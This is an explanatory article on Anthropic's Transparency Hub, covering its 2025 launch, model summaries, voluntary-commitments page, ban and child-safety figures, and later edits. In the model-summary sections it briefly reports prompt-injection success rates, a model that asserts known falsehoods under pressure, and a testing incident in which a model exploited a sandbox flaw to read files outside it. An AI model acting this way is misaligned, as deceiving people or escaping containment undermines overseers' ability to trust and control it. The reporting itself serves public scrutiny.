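# Anthropic's Transparency Hub: its launch, design and changes

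## What is the Transparency Hub, and why did Anthropic set it up?

The Transparency Hub is a section of the website of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Anthropic uses it to publish short summaries of its models, figures on the accounts it bans and the legal requests it receives, and an account of how it meets its voluntary pledges. On the Hub's front page in October 2026, Anthropic (2026) described it as a look at the company's "key processes, programs, and practices for responsible AI development". The company announced the Hub under its present name in February 2025, though the oldest part, a page about voluntary commitments, is dated three months earlier.

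Much of the Hub summarizes or links to documents that Anthropic publishes elsewhere, so it helps to know what those documents are and where readers had to look for them in 2024, before the Hub existed.

### System cards, policies and pledges

A system card is the long document that Anthropic publishes with a model to report what the model can do, where it falls short and how it did in safety tests. In 2024 the company mostly used the older name, model card. On its commitments page, dated 19 November 2024, Anthropic (2024) said these documents include performance on benchmarks, known limitations and potential risks, the results of safety evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and information on training. In its policy proposal *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic asked AI developers generally to publish a summary of this sort.

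Anthropic wrote in one place on the commitments page that it published a card or an addendum with each new model release, and in another that it published a card only with each new model *family*. The two statements are consistent if a family got a full card and its later members got addenda. A reader who wanted the test results for a particular Claude model therefore had to know which family it belonged to, and possibly read two documents.

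The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, is Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It sets thresholds, which are capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to hold under Anthropic's existing safeguards. Anthropic tests its models for signs of these capabilities and commits to adding stronger security and deployment measures once a model reaches a threshold. In the commitments page's text dated 2024, the thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that carries out AI research and development on its own.

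In 2024, people kept up with this policy mainly through news posts. Anthropic's *Newsroom*, which lists the company's announcements, has one post for the original RSP, another with reflections on it and a third for an updated version. The reflections are labeled "Policy" and the other two posts are labeled "Announcements", alongside product launches and funding rounds.

Anthropic's Usage Policy sets out what people may do with its products. Among other things, it forbids child exploitation, sexually explicit content, political campaigning and terrorist activity. Anthropic enforces the policy with classifiers, automated scanners that look for violations in what users type and what Claude answers. The company can also alter a prompt to prevent a harmful response, or restrict and close accounts. It announced changes to the policy in news posts but kept the policy itself with the site's legal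 pages. In an August 2025 version of the commitments page, Anthropic (2025) still linked to the RSP at a news address and to the Usage Policy at a legal one.

Voluntary commitments are pledges a company makes without being legally required to, usually with no penalty for breaking them. The best-known set for AI companies came from the White House in 2023, and Anthropic was one of the first seven companies to sign, in July. The signatories promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and report publicly on capabilities and limitations.

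Evidence that Anthropic was keeping its pledges was probably the hardest of all this material to find. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. After one year, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä wrote to the seven original signatories for *MIT Technology Review* to ask about their progress, and all but Inflection replied.

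Readers without a journalist's access had to piece the answer together. The newsroom list has a post on child-safety principles, four on the 2024 elections, and a 2023 post that covers a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. Security certificates were on a separate site called the Trust Center, and details on personal data were spread across a Privacy Center, a Help Center and the Privacy Policy.

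### From a commitments page to a hub

The page of 19 November 2024 was Anthropic's first attempt to put its answers to these pledges in one place. The regulatory news service MLex reported on it a week later, on 26 November. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, called it a "Voluntary Commitment Hub" and counted 72 promises that Anthropic had made over the previous 16 months, a period going back to July 2023, the month of the White House signing. Anthropic's policy chief explained the decision to publish as "Walk the walk when you talk the talk," and suggested that it could start standard-setting for AI providers. Swift also wrote that Anthropic had published the page "quietly", which fits with its absence from the newsroom list.

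The page's own list names only eight sets of commitments, so Swift presumably reached 72 by counting the separate promises inside them. That would make the number unsurprising, since Wang and colleagues split the 2023 White House commitments alone into 30 items when they scored companies on them.

Four of the eight sets concern AI development in general:

- the G7's Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct
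- the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the AI summit in Seoul
- the Seoul AI Business Pledge
- the White House commitments of 2023

The remaining four each deal with one kind of abuse:

- the Munich accord on AI and elections
- the principles of the child-safety organisation Thorn on preventing child sexual abuse
- a second group of White House commitments, on image-based sexual abuse
- the Christchurch Call, on terrorist and violent extremist content

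Anthropic arranged the page by subject, with a line of "Related Commitments" under each. The entry on the RSP, for example, lists the G7 code and both Seoul documents as pledges that the policy helps to meet. A later entry on public reporting covers model cards, the RSP, published research, the Usage Policy and user guides, and lists the same three pledges. This arrangement let Anthropic use one description to answer several pledges, but a reader who wants to check whether it has kept a particular pledge has to look through every subject for mentions of it. Readers can't do this for the 2023 White House commitments, which in the surviving copy appear in the list of eight but not under any subject.

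The date on that copy is misleading. It says "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", but the copy describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project on how people use Claude at work. Anthropic launched that project on 10 February 2025, according to Plushcap's *February 2025 Summaries* (2025), a third-party digest of company blogs. The copy also mentions a certificate for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, which Plushcap lists as news of 13 January 2025. Anthropic therefore edited the text after the date shown, and some of the wording may not date from November 2024. The general layout seems original, because Swift's article, written in the page's first week, mentions risk assessment and mitigation, security and privacy, and public awareness, and the copy has sections under all three names.

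In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) gave the Hub's former name as "Tracking Voluntary Commitments". It is unclear whether "Voluntary Commitment Hub" was also an official title or just MLex's description. There is little doubt that the Hub continues the old page, because the old web address still works and leads to the current Voluntary Commitments page. Anthropic (2026) last updated that page on 23 July 2026, and it opens with the same paragraph as the copy dated 2024.

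### The February 2025 announcement

Anthropic announced the Transparency Hub on 27 February 2025, three days after it released the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The post was short, at 290 words by Plushcap's count, and the company placed it in its newsroom under "Societal Impacts". The fullest rewording of it is C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches Transparency Hub for AI Safety*, on a website for programmers, which keeps Anthropic's "we" throughout. In that version the Hub was to cover six areas:

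- how Anthropic tests and evaluates its models for safety
- how it detects abuse of its platform and enforces its rules
- its internal policies for managing risk
- its strategies for dealing with effects on society
- its research on AI safety
- its protections for security and privacy during development

Anthropic intended the hub for users, policymakers and "stakeholders", a broad term that could include customers, researchers and campaigners. It also promised to expand its reporting as AI capabilities advanced.

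The new element was enforcement data for July to December 2024, which Anthropic (2025) published on a page called Platform Security, dated the same day as the announcement. The company had banned 1.1 million accounts. It had received 36,000 appeals, roughly three for every hundred bans, and overturned 1,500 bans as a result, or about one for every 24 appeals. Anthropic did not break the bans down by reason, so the figures show the scale of enforcement but not whether a typical ban was for fraud, spam or something much worse.

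Anthropic also said it reported 421 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic finds such material by hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with the fingerprints of known images.

A separate document covered government requests for user data in the same six months. Anthropic had received one request, concerning one account, for the kind of basic account information a subpoena can demand, and had handed over nothing. It had received no requests for the content of conversations and no emergency requests. It gave the number of US national security demands only as a range, 0 to 99. That range was for 2023, because Anthropic reports these demands with a year's delay.

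Anthropic called this its second periodic report on such requests. The current list of reports on the Hub's data page begins with January to June 2024, so Anthropic seems to have started the series before the Hub existed and then moved it there. The Hub's figures for bans, appeals and reports to NCMEC start later, with the second half of 2024.

### What problem was the Hub meant to solve?

Two problems could justify a site like this. A company that has signed many pledges has to explain itself repeatedly, often on the same points, and would like to write the explanation once. Outside readers need to be able to find that explanation. A single well-organised site might help with both, but a company could solve the first problem while doing little about the second.

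Anthropic's stated reason for setting up the Hub was to handle many documentation requirements through one framework. Plushcap's summary says the Hub is meant to address "diverse documentation requirements across transparency initiatives and voluntary commitments" in this way. C# Corner similarly describes the challenge as "multiple documentation requirements" and the answer as a "unified, structured framework". Both accounts are secondhand summaries, but they agree closely, and Anthropic makes the same point at the top of its commitments page, where it writes that its experience with several voluntary frameworks had revealed "considerable overlap in their core requirements around safety, security, and responsible development".

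Both summaries of the post and the commitments page suggest that scattered disclosure was not Anthropic's stated reason for building the Hub. Neither summary mentions Anthropic saying that its own disclosures were scattered or hard to find, though the summaries could have left out a passing remark.

Wang and colleagues, researchers outside Anthropic who reviewed hundreds of company documents, complain that AI companies often take documents down, "bury important documentation several layers deep" or fail to summarise what they have done about their public commitments. They were describing 16 companies together, not Anthropic in particular. Their paper appeared in August 2025, too late to have prompted the Hub.

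Still, it seems a fair description of Anthropic in 2024, when a reader had to search a mixture of news posts, legal pages, model cards and help sites. The same study suggests that much of the relevant material did exist. Using only what companies had made public by the end of 2024, after the commitments page appeared but before the Hub did, the researchers gave Anthropic 83.3%, or 25 of 30 items. That put it level with OpenAI and Microsoft at the top of a field that averaged 52.3%. The measure is generous in some respects, since the researchers gave a point on the vaguer promises for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, and it does not account for how long the evidence took to find. But the score does suggest that for readers of Anthropic's disclosures in 2024, hard-to-find information was a bigger obstacle than missing information.

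Anthropic also wrote on its Platform Security page that it was sharing enforcement data "to enable meaningful public dialogue about AI platform safety". According to C# Corner's version of the announcement, openness builds trust and accountability, and companies working on advanced AI have a responsibility to share their safety practices, especially while regulation is still taking shape. The policy chief's remark to MLex about standard-setting relates to this last point. In late 2024 there was no agreed format for AI companies to report on their own safety work. A company that published one early and invited comments from policymakers, as Anthropic did, had some chance of influencing what regulators would later ask of all AI companies. Wanting that influence is compatible with sincerely wanting to be open, and nothing Anthropic published at the time shows how much each motive mattered.

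## How is the Hub organised, and what does each part contain?

The Hub has three main pages, which Anthropic updates separately. They are the Model Report, which summarises Claude models; the Voluntary Commitments page; and System Trust and Reporting (originally Platform Security), which contains data on bans, child safety and legal requests.

### The Model Report

In the version dated 2 October 2026, the Model Report has 19 summaries, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026). Anthropic keeps the summaries of retired models and marks those models as no longer available. The Claude Opus 4.1 summary is only a few lines that refer readers to the Opus 4 summary and a system card addendum.

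Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a good example to work through because its entry has all twelve fields that Anthropic uses on the page. The entries for the five models from September and October 2026 have only eight.

| Field | What the Opus 5 entry contains | In the five newest entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | One or two sentences on the model's strengths | Yes |
| Benchmarked capabilities | A pointer to section 8 of the system card | Yes |
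| Acceptable uses | A link to the Usage Policy | Yes |
| Release date | July 2026 | Yes |
| Access surfaces | Claude.ai, Claude Code, Anthropic's API, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | No |
| Software integration guidance | A link to the developer documentation | No |
| Modalities | Input: text, voice dictation and images. Output: text and diagrams | Yes |
| Knowledge cutoff date | May 2026 | No |
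| Software and hardware used in development | Three cloud providers and three programming frameworks | No |
| Model architecture and training methodology | Two sentences on pretraining and post-training | Yes |
| Training data | Public information from online sources, public and private datasets, user data, and synthetic data from other models | Yes |
| Testing methods and results | The safeguards Anthropic chose and a selection of safety results | Yes |

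The knowledge cutoff is probably the most useful of the four fields missing from the newer entries, because it indicates which recent events a model's training data is likely to cover. The architecture field does not describe the architecture. Its two sentences are the same for every model from Opus 4.8 onwards, apart from the model's name.

The testing field is by far the longest. For Opus 5, it begins with the release decision. Anthropic used "ASL-3 protections", treated the model as having "CB-1 capabilities" and considered "autonomy threat model 1" applicable. The entry does not define these terms. ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, a set of security and misuse safeguards under the RSP. A model has CB-1 capabilities if people with only basic technical training could get substantial help from it in producing chemical or biological weapons of a kind that already exists. Autonomy threat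 model 1 concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to pursue goals on their own and covertly. The Hub defines this last term only in the entry for Opus 4.7.

The results come next. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm on claude.ai, Opus 5 responded appropriately 90% of the time, up from 85% for Opus 4.8, though Anthropic found some of the model's answers too long for a person in distress. Another test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads during a task. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 16.5% for the best model from another company.

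The field ends with the RSP evaluations. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed its thresholds for automating AI research or for developing novel weapons. It also called the model's alignment risk (the risk that it behaves in ways Anthropic did not intend) "very low". In the entries for newer models, Anthropic writes that it raised its estimate of this risk to "low" in August 2026, after incidents during cybersecurity testing. The Opus 5 entry still listed the risk as "very low" in October, so the summaries are better read as assessments from around the time of release than as current ones.

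Anthropic also summarises different tests for different models. The Sonnet 5.5 entry covers political even-handedness and honesty, the Haiku 5.5 entry covers elections and safety when the model acts as an agent, and the Opus 5.5 entry covers disordered eating and attempts to escape a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment). Charts and comparisons with other Claude models help a little, but readers can't learn from the Sonnet 5.5 summary how that model handles a conversation about disordered eating.

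### What the summaries leave to the system card

Only the system cards contain the complete safety results, the detailed descriptions of the tests and most of the benchmark scores. Some of the Hub's text comes almost directly from the cards. For example, the Hub and the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 both describe the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, and both use the phrase "no new concerning alignment properties".

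The selection of findings for the Hub can matter a good deal. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and in the Hub's summary Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "somewhat more honest" than previously released models. In the system card, Anthropic also reports that the model is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. The two findings come from different tests and can both be true, but only the favourable one is on the Hub. The card also describes an incident during external testing in which the model exploited a flaw in a sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and left it out of the Hub's summaries.

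Anthropic also publishes unfavourable results on the Hub. In the Sonnet 5.5 entry, for instance, it reports that the model did worse than Sonnet 5 on a test of honesty under pressure and gave slightly more wrong answers to factual questions.

The Hub also omits smaller details from the system cards. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on what they disclose, quotes the Claude 4 system card on training data. The Hub's entry for the Claude 4 models repeats the card's list of data sources word for word, but leaves out its explanation that Anthropic runs its own web crawler and follows website owners' instructions about it.

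The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also has a dated list of corrections, which the Hub's summaries lack. On 25 June 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) changed "low" alignment risk to "very low" in the card's executive summary to match the body of the document. The Hub's summaries contain errors too, though most are harmless. The Sonnet 5 entry introduces its results as coming from the "Claude 4.8 system card", and the Mythos 5.1 entry mentions "UC Santa 50 Barbara", where the 50 is presumably a page number from the PDF. The error in the Fable 5.1 entry is more serious, because its "Agentic Coding" section opens with a paragraph of results for the older Mythos 5, which Anthropic seems to have copied from a test of political influence campaigns.

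### The Voluntary Commitments page

In the 23 July 2026 version of this page, Anthropic describes its practices under 21 subjects, grouped into risk assessment, cybersecurity and privacy, public awareness, societal impact, and safeguards against particular abuses. As in the August 2025 version, subjects end with a line listing related commitments. The only exception is the subject on data-centre costs, where Anthropic promises to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices but lists no related commitments.

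Under the subject "Internal and External Risk Assessments", for example, Anthropic lists nine techniques, including regular evaluations, red teaming, expert consultations, testing by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and certification of its management system. In the line underneath, Anthropic names four sets of pledges: the G7 code, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the Seoul AI Business Pledge and a newer set from the Trusted Tech Alliance.

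This is convenient for readers who want to know how Anthropic assesses risk, and it also puts related policies next to each other. Under risk identification, a reader can compare the RSP with the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which sets out how Anthropic meets legal duties such as those in California's AI safety law, SB 53. Anthropic says its RSP thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The FCF also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation.

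Checking a pledge is much harder, because Anthropic names whole documents, not individual clauses. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, for example, appear under five subjects: the RSP and FCF, risk identification, risk assessments, information sharing, and public reporting. To check whether Anthropic is keeping one of these commitments, a reader has to open the original document, find the clause, work out which subject deals with it, and judge whether the practice described there is enough. The G7 code appears under 13 subjects.

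Anthropic lists nine risk-assessment techniques that it "may employ", so the list does not establish that it used all of them, or any given one on a particular model. Readers have to consult the system cards for that evidence.

The narrower pledges are easier to check. The Munich accord on elections appears under two subjects, prohibited uses in general and election integrity. The election integrity subject includes fairly specific measures, such as a banner that sends people with voting questions to official sources. The White House commitments of 2023, by contrast, still do not appear under any subject.

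### Bans and appeals

The System Trust and Reporting page, also dated 23 July 2026, has large headline figures for the latest half-year and links to archived copies for the earlier ones. Put together, the four versions give this series:

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as share of appeals | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 421 pieces of content |
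| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 15,079 reports |

Anthropic does not define "banned account", so it is unclear whether the first column includes temporary suspensions. An appeal is a banned user's request for a review, and an overturned ban is one that Anthropic reversed. The percentages are approximate because Anthropic rounds its figures and may not decide an appeal in the same half-year that the user filed it.

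Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. Appeals grew at nearly the same rate, staying at about three or four per hundred bans, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic still reversed only about one ban in 270, since most banned users never appealed. Many of them may have been spammers or fraudsters with no reason to appeal, and others may not have thought it worth the effort.

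Anthropic does not explain any of this. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more generous in its reviews. Age checks could also have contributed. Anthropic writes on the commitments page that it disables accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 and restores them if the user proves their age. These cases would raise both numbers if Anthropic counts them as bans and successful appeals, but it does not say whether it does.

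The stated grounds for bans also changed. In August 2025, Anthropic listed only violations of the Usage Policy, as it had in February. By January 2026, it had added its consumer and commercial terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which sets out where people may use Claude. The totals for the two halves of 2025 may therefore cover bans on different grounds. The added grounds do not by themselves explain the jump in 2026, because the wording was the same in July 2026 as in January. Anthropic could have begun enforcing one of the added rules much more heavily, but outsiders can't tell without a breakdown of bans by reason.

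### Reports to NCMEC

The child-safety column has similar problems. Until mid-2025, Anthropic described only hash-matching, which detects only known images. The January 2026 version of the page, covering the second half of 2025, also mentions "detection classifiers", which can find new material. The total for that half-year was about eight times the previous one. Some of that growth probably comes from better detection, so the figures are a poor guide to how much abuse material people tried to upload.

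In the next version, Anthropic changed the unit from pieces of content (July to December 2025) to reports submitted to NCMEC (January to June 2026). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives both numbers for the first half of 2026, and they are very close, at 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content. Anthropic's two numbers could be further apart, since one report could cover several files, and a report about grooming might not include an image at all.

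Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) uses yet another unit, giving a count of 859 "images" between mid-April 2024 and the end of March 2025. That period overlaps with two of the half-years in the table but matches neither.

For 2026, Anthropic does at least divide the total into categories for the first time:

- 12,614 reports from hash-matching
- 2,018 from the classifier for new material
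- 193 others, covering grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent risk to a child

These add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the published total of 15,079. Anthropic does not explain the gap, which could reflect a fourth category left off the page or a mistake. The gap is under 2% of the total, so it hardly affects the main finding that most of the reports came from matching known images.

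### Government requests for data

Anthropic publishes its figures on government requests in separate PDF reports linked from the same page. It divides the requests into four types. Content requests are legal demands for what a user typed or what Claude answered, and US authorities might use a search warrant to make one. Non-content requests are for basic account details such as a name or email address. Emergency requests involve a danger of death or serious injury. In a preservation request, an agency asks Anthropic to keep data while the agency obtains the legal papers to demand it. Anthropic does not have to hand anything over at that stage.

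After the single request in late 2024, Anthropic reported none at all for January to June 2025. The next half-year was busier:

| July–December 2025 | Requests | Accounts | Requests where Anthropic provided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Non-content | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preservation | 7 | 29 | Not applicable |

Anthropic therefore gave data in response to nine of the 22 content and non-content requests. These are small numbers for a service of this size; OpenAI received 146 content and 620 non-content requests in the following six months. The earlier Anthropic reports have no row for preservation requests, so it is unclear whether the company received none or did not count them.

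US national security demands are even harder to track. Both reports for 2025 give the same range for 2024, 0 to 99 demands, which doesn't show whether there were any.

These reports also come out later than the ban figures. In July 2026, the Hub had ban figures up to June 2026 but no report on government requests after December 2025. The August 2025 and January 2026 versions of the page had the same six-month lag.

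### Which policies are on the Hub itself?

The Hub mostly holds descriptions and data. It contains very few of Anthropic's policies in full, and links to the main ones elsewhere. The Usage Policy and the terms of service are still with the site's legal pages. The Voluntary Commitments page summarises the RSP and the FCF in a few paragraphs, but both are separate documents. The system cards and Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, are also separate. The rules on how Anthropic answers government requests are in the Anthropic Privacy Center, and the instructions for appealing a ban are in the Help Center.

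The main exception is the protocol on how Anthropic responds to users who express suicidal thoughts or talk about self-harm. It has its own section on the System Trust and Reporting page, with a link to a PDF on Anthropic's file server. Anthropic handles several reports in the same way, including those on government requests and the content-moderation reports required by the EU's Digital Services Act. Its threat intelligence reports, on misuse of Claude for things like hacking, appear in the same list of links, but in the January 2026 version all three lead to news posts.

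## What has Anthropic changed on the Hub since launch?

Since February 2025, Anthropic has renamed one of the Hub's pages, added reports required by law, rewritten several passages to match new policies, and temporarily dropped a well-known set of pledges from its list. None of the dated copies of the Hub includes a change log, so readers have to find most of these edits by comparing versions. They can compare three copies of the Voluntary Commitments page, labelled 19 November 2024, 28 August 2025 and 23 July 2026, and four of the data page, from February and August 2025 and January and July 2026. The copies are months apart, so they usually show that a change happened between two dates, but not the exact day.

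### Additions to the two pages

Anthropic launched the data page as Platform Security. By 7 August 2025, it had renamed the page System Trust and Reporting and added "our approach to user safety and wellbeing" to the subjects listed in the opening sentence. This presumably refers to the protocol on suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic had added by the same date. Anthropic did not explain the new name, but "security" had only loosely described a page about banned accounts and government requests. The web address changed later than the name. On 28 August, the commitments page still linked to an address ending in "platform-security".

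The main additions since launch are:

| Addition | Page | Last copy without it | First copy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm protocol | Data page | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Staff reporting channels | Commitments page | Labelled November 2024 | August 2025 |
| Threat intelligence reports | Data page | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| DSA reports | Data page | August 2025 | January 2026 |
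| FCF | Commitments page | August 2025 | July 2026 |
| Risk Reports, on the overall risk from Anthropic's models | Commitments page | August 2025 | July 2026 |

The oldest of the three threat intelligence reports in the January 2026 version came out in April 2025, before Anthropic published the August version, which did not include it.

The paragraph on staff reporting describes three channels: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of the RSP. For a while, this paragraph was the main information on whistleblowing that Anthropic could show outsiders. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), which contains the company's safety survey answers, Anthropic said it had a whistleblowing policy but had not made it public. Asked why, it referred the institute to this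 part of the Hub and said it expected to share more soon.

Anthropic has since published the policy, according to AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies. By AIWI's count, four of the six major companies still had not. In the July 2026 version of the Hub, the paragraph is headed "Whistleblowing and Anti-retaliation Policy", but its text is the same as in August 2025.

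### Legal duties on a page of pledges

Anthropic has a legal duty to publish the DSA reports and the FCF. It has no such duty to publish the Hub's earlier contents, such as its ban figures, though stopping might break a promise.

The first DSA report covers May to December 2025, and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the EU law. Web search seems to be one of them, since Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes in its overview how the company and its outside search provider block web addresses with illegal or policy-violating content. The figures are in a separate spreadsheet that uses templates prescribed by an EU regulation. The templates should make these figures easier to compare over time than the Hub's voluntary ones, because Anthropic chooses what to count on the Hub and has already changed the unit for its child-safety reports.

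The FCF is on the Voluntary Commitments page, which is an odd place for a document about legal compliance. Anthropic explains there that the FCF is its "compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP is a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it. But the related commitments listed under this entry are the same three voluntary pledges as in 2024, from the G7 and the Seoul summit, so a reader who skips the main text could easily mistake the FCF for another voluntary policy.

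Critics think the distinction matters a lot. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher objects that Anthropic could have submitted the RSP to satisfy SB 53 but wrote a "significantly thinner" document, the FCF, just before the law took effect. In Gallagher's account, the FCF defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, so the law holds Anthropic to a vague document rather than to the RSP's detailed promises.

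Anthropic's summary on the Hub mentions a tiered system and an "approach to mitigations", but not what Anthropic must do when a model reaches a given tier. Readers have to read the FCF itself to judge whether Gallagher is right.

Anthropic also added legal compliance to its entry on AI-generated content. In August 2025 it wrote only that it was exploring developments in watermarking, which marks content as machine-made. By July 2026 it had added that it was "preparing for compliance with applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines".

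### Rewritten passages

Some edits on the commitments page follow changes in what Anthropic does or allows. The three most important are:

| Subject | Copy labelled November 2024 | July 2026 | Policy change behind the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on user data | By default, models are "not trained on any user prompt or output data" | Customers "can choose to opt-out of model training" | New consumer terms, August 2025 |
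| RSP thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research and development | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development in key domains | RSP version 3.0, February 2026 |
| Elections | No "activities related to political campaigns or elections" | No "disruptive and deceptive activities related to elections" | Revised Usage Policy, August 2025 |

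The first edit reflects a reversal in Anthropic's default on training with users' chats. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on chats from Free, Pro and Max accounts unless users opted out. The change did not apply to business and API customers.

The Hub's new wording is less informative than the old. In the earlier text, Anthropic told free users, Pro users and API customers that it did not train on their data by default. In the July 2026 text, it refers to "customers" under both its commercial and consumer terms, and mentions the opt-out without saying what happens to people who don't use it. Someone with a free account could read that sentence and not realise that Anthropic trains on their chats unless they opt out.

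The edit to the RSP thresholds also omits the most disputed change in version 3.0, which dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not meet the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes this as the reviewers' main worry because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The reviewers became more positive after examining the changes more closely. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards, and they thought the new Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals would make the company more transparent, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting.

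Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, on why Anthropic made the change. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to those capabilities could force a costly slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

On the Hub, Anthropic writes only that it updated the RSP to reflect its "current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk". It does describe the Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It also kept the earliest copy's sentence promising additional safeguards when models reach certain thresholds. That sentence may still be accurate, but someone who relied on the Hub would not learn that Anthropic had made a pause commitment and then dropped it.

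The elections edit came earlier. In mid-August 2025, Anthropic announced a revised Usage Policy that would take effect a month later. The revision replaced a broad ban on campaigning and lobbying content with narrower bans on deception, disruption and voter targeting. Anthropic had added the narrower wording to the commitments page by 28 August, before the new policy took effect.

Further down the same August version, though, Anthropic still described testing for risks from "campaigning, lobbying, and election related misuse". It also kept a passage, written around the 2024 US election, about steering Claude away from posting on social media or registering web domains. By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced both with measures such as a test of whether Claude searches the web when someone asks a time-sensitive question about an election.

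Other edits are only a few words long, but some of them weaken a promise:

- In the copy labelled 2024, Anthropic had "launched an initiative" to fund outside evaluations, under the heading on sharing information. By August 2025 it "may fund" them, although it still mentioned the initiative elsewhere on the page.
- Of the two differing promises about model cards in the earliest copy, only the narrower one, about new model families, was left by August 2025.
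- Outside evaluators used to test models under settings that prevent Anthropic from storing the content. By July 2026 this applied "when eligible".

Anthropic strengthened other passages. In August 2025 it was building a tool to detect new child sexual abuse material, and by July 2026 it had classifiers for this running on Claude.ai. It also replaced a statement that it was "adopting interventions" to keep such material out of its training data with one that it applies filters to some of its datasets. The small edits don't all go in one direction, and a few may only correct statements that were too broad.

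### Which pledges has Anthropic added?

The copies labelled November 2024 and August 2025 have the same eight sets of commitments. By July 2026, two new names appear in the lines of related commitments:

- **Trusted Tech Alliance**, under seven subjects, including cybersecurity, personal data, technical standards and corporate governance
- **New Delhi Frontier AI Impact**, under economic research and access to models, and presumably from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026

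Anthropic added text to fit them, including a new subject on corporate governance. It covers Anthropic's legal form, its funding rounds and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect members of the company's board. The entry on access to models now describes how Anthropic tests Claude in different languages and cultural settings. In the two earlier copies, it mostly covered the number of countries where Claude was available and Anthropic's support for public research computing.

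Like the promise on electricity prices, the White House's Pledge to America's Youth does not appear in any line of related commitments. The pledge is an AI education initiative from Donald Trump's second presidency. Anthropic has mentioned its work for the pledge since August 2025, but that version's list of eight does not include it.

### The missing White House commitments

The change that drew the most attention was Anthropic's removal of the July 2023 White House commitments, made under Joe Biden. The Midas Project noticed the removal and reported it in a series of posts on X, which TechCrunch covered on 5 March 2025. According to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, a reworded copy of TechCrunch's article, Anthropic had removed the commitments the week before, apparently without notice. Anthropic announced the Hub that same week.

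The missing pledges included sharing information about AI risks with governments and other companies, and researching bias and discrimination. The Hub still listed the separate White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, also from Biden's presidency.

The timing suggested a possible political explanation, because Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January and OpenAI had taken down a page about its work on diversity. The Midas Project pointed out that the 2023 commitments had no time limit and did not depend on which party held the presidency.

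The pledges were meant to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which was for a second group of companies. The US had no such federal regulations in March 2025, so this condition would not have given Anthropic a reason to drop the pledges, and the company did not claim otherwise.

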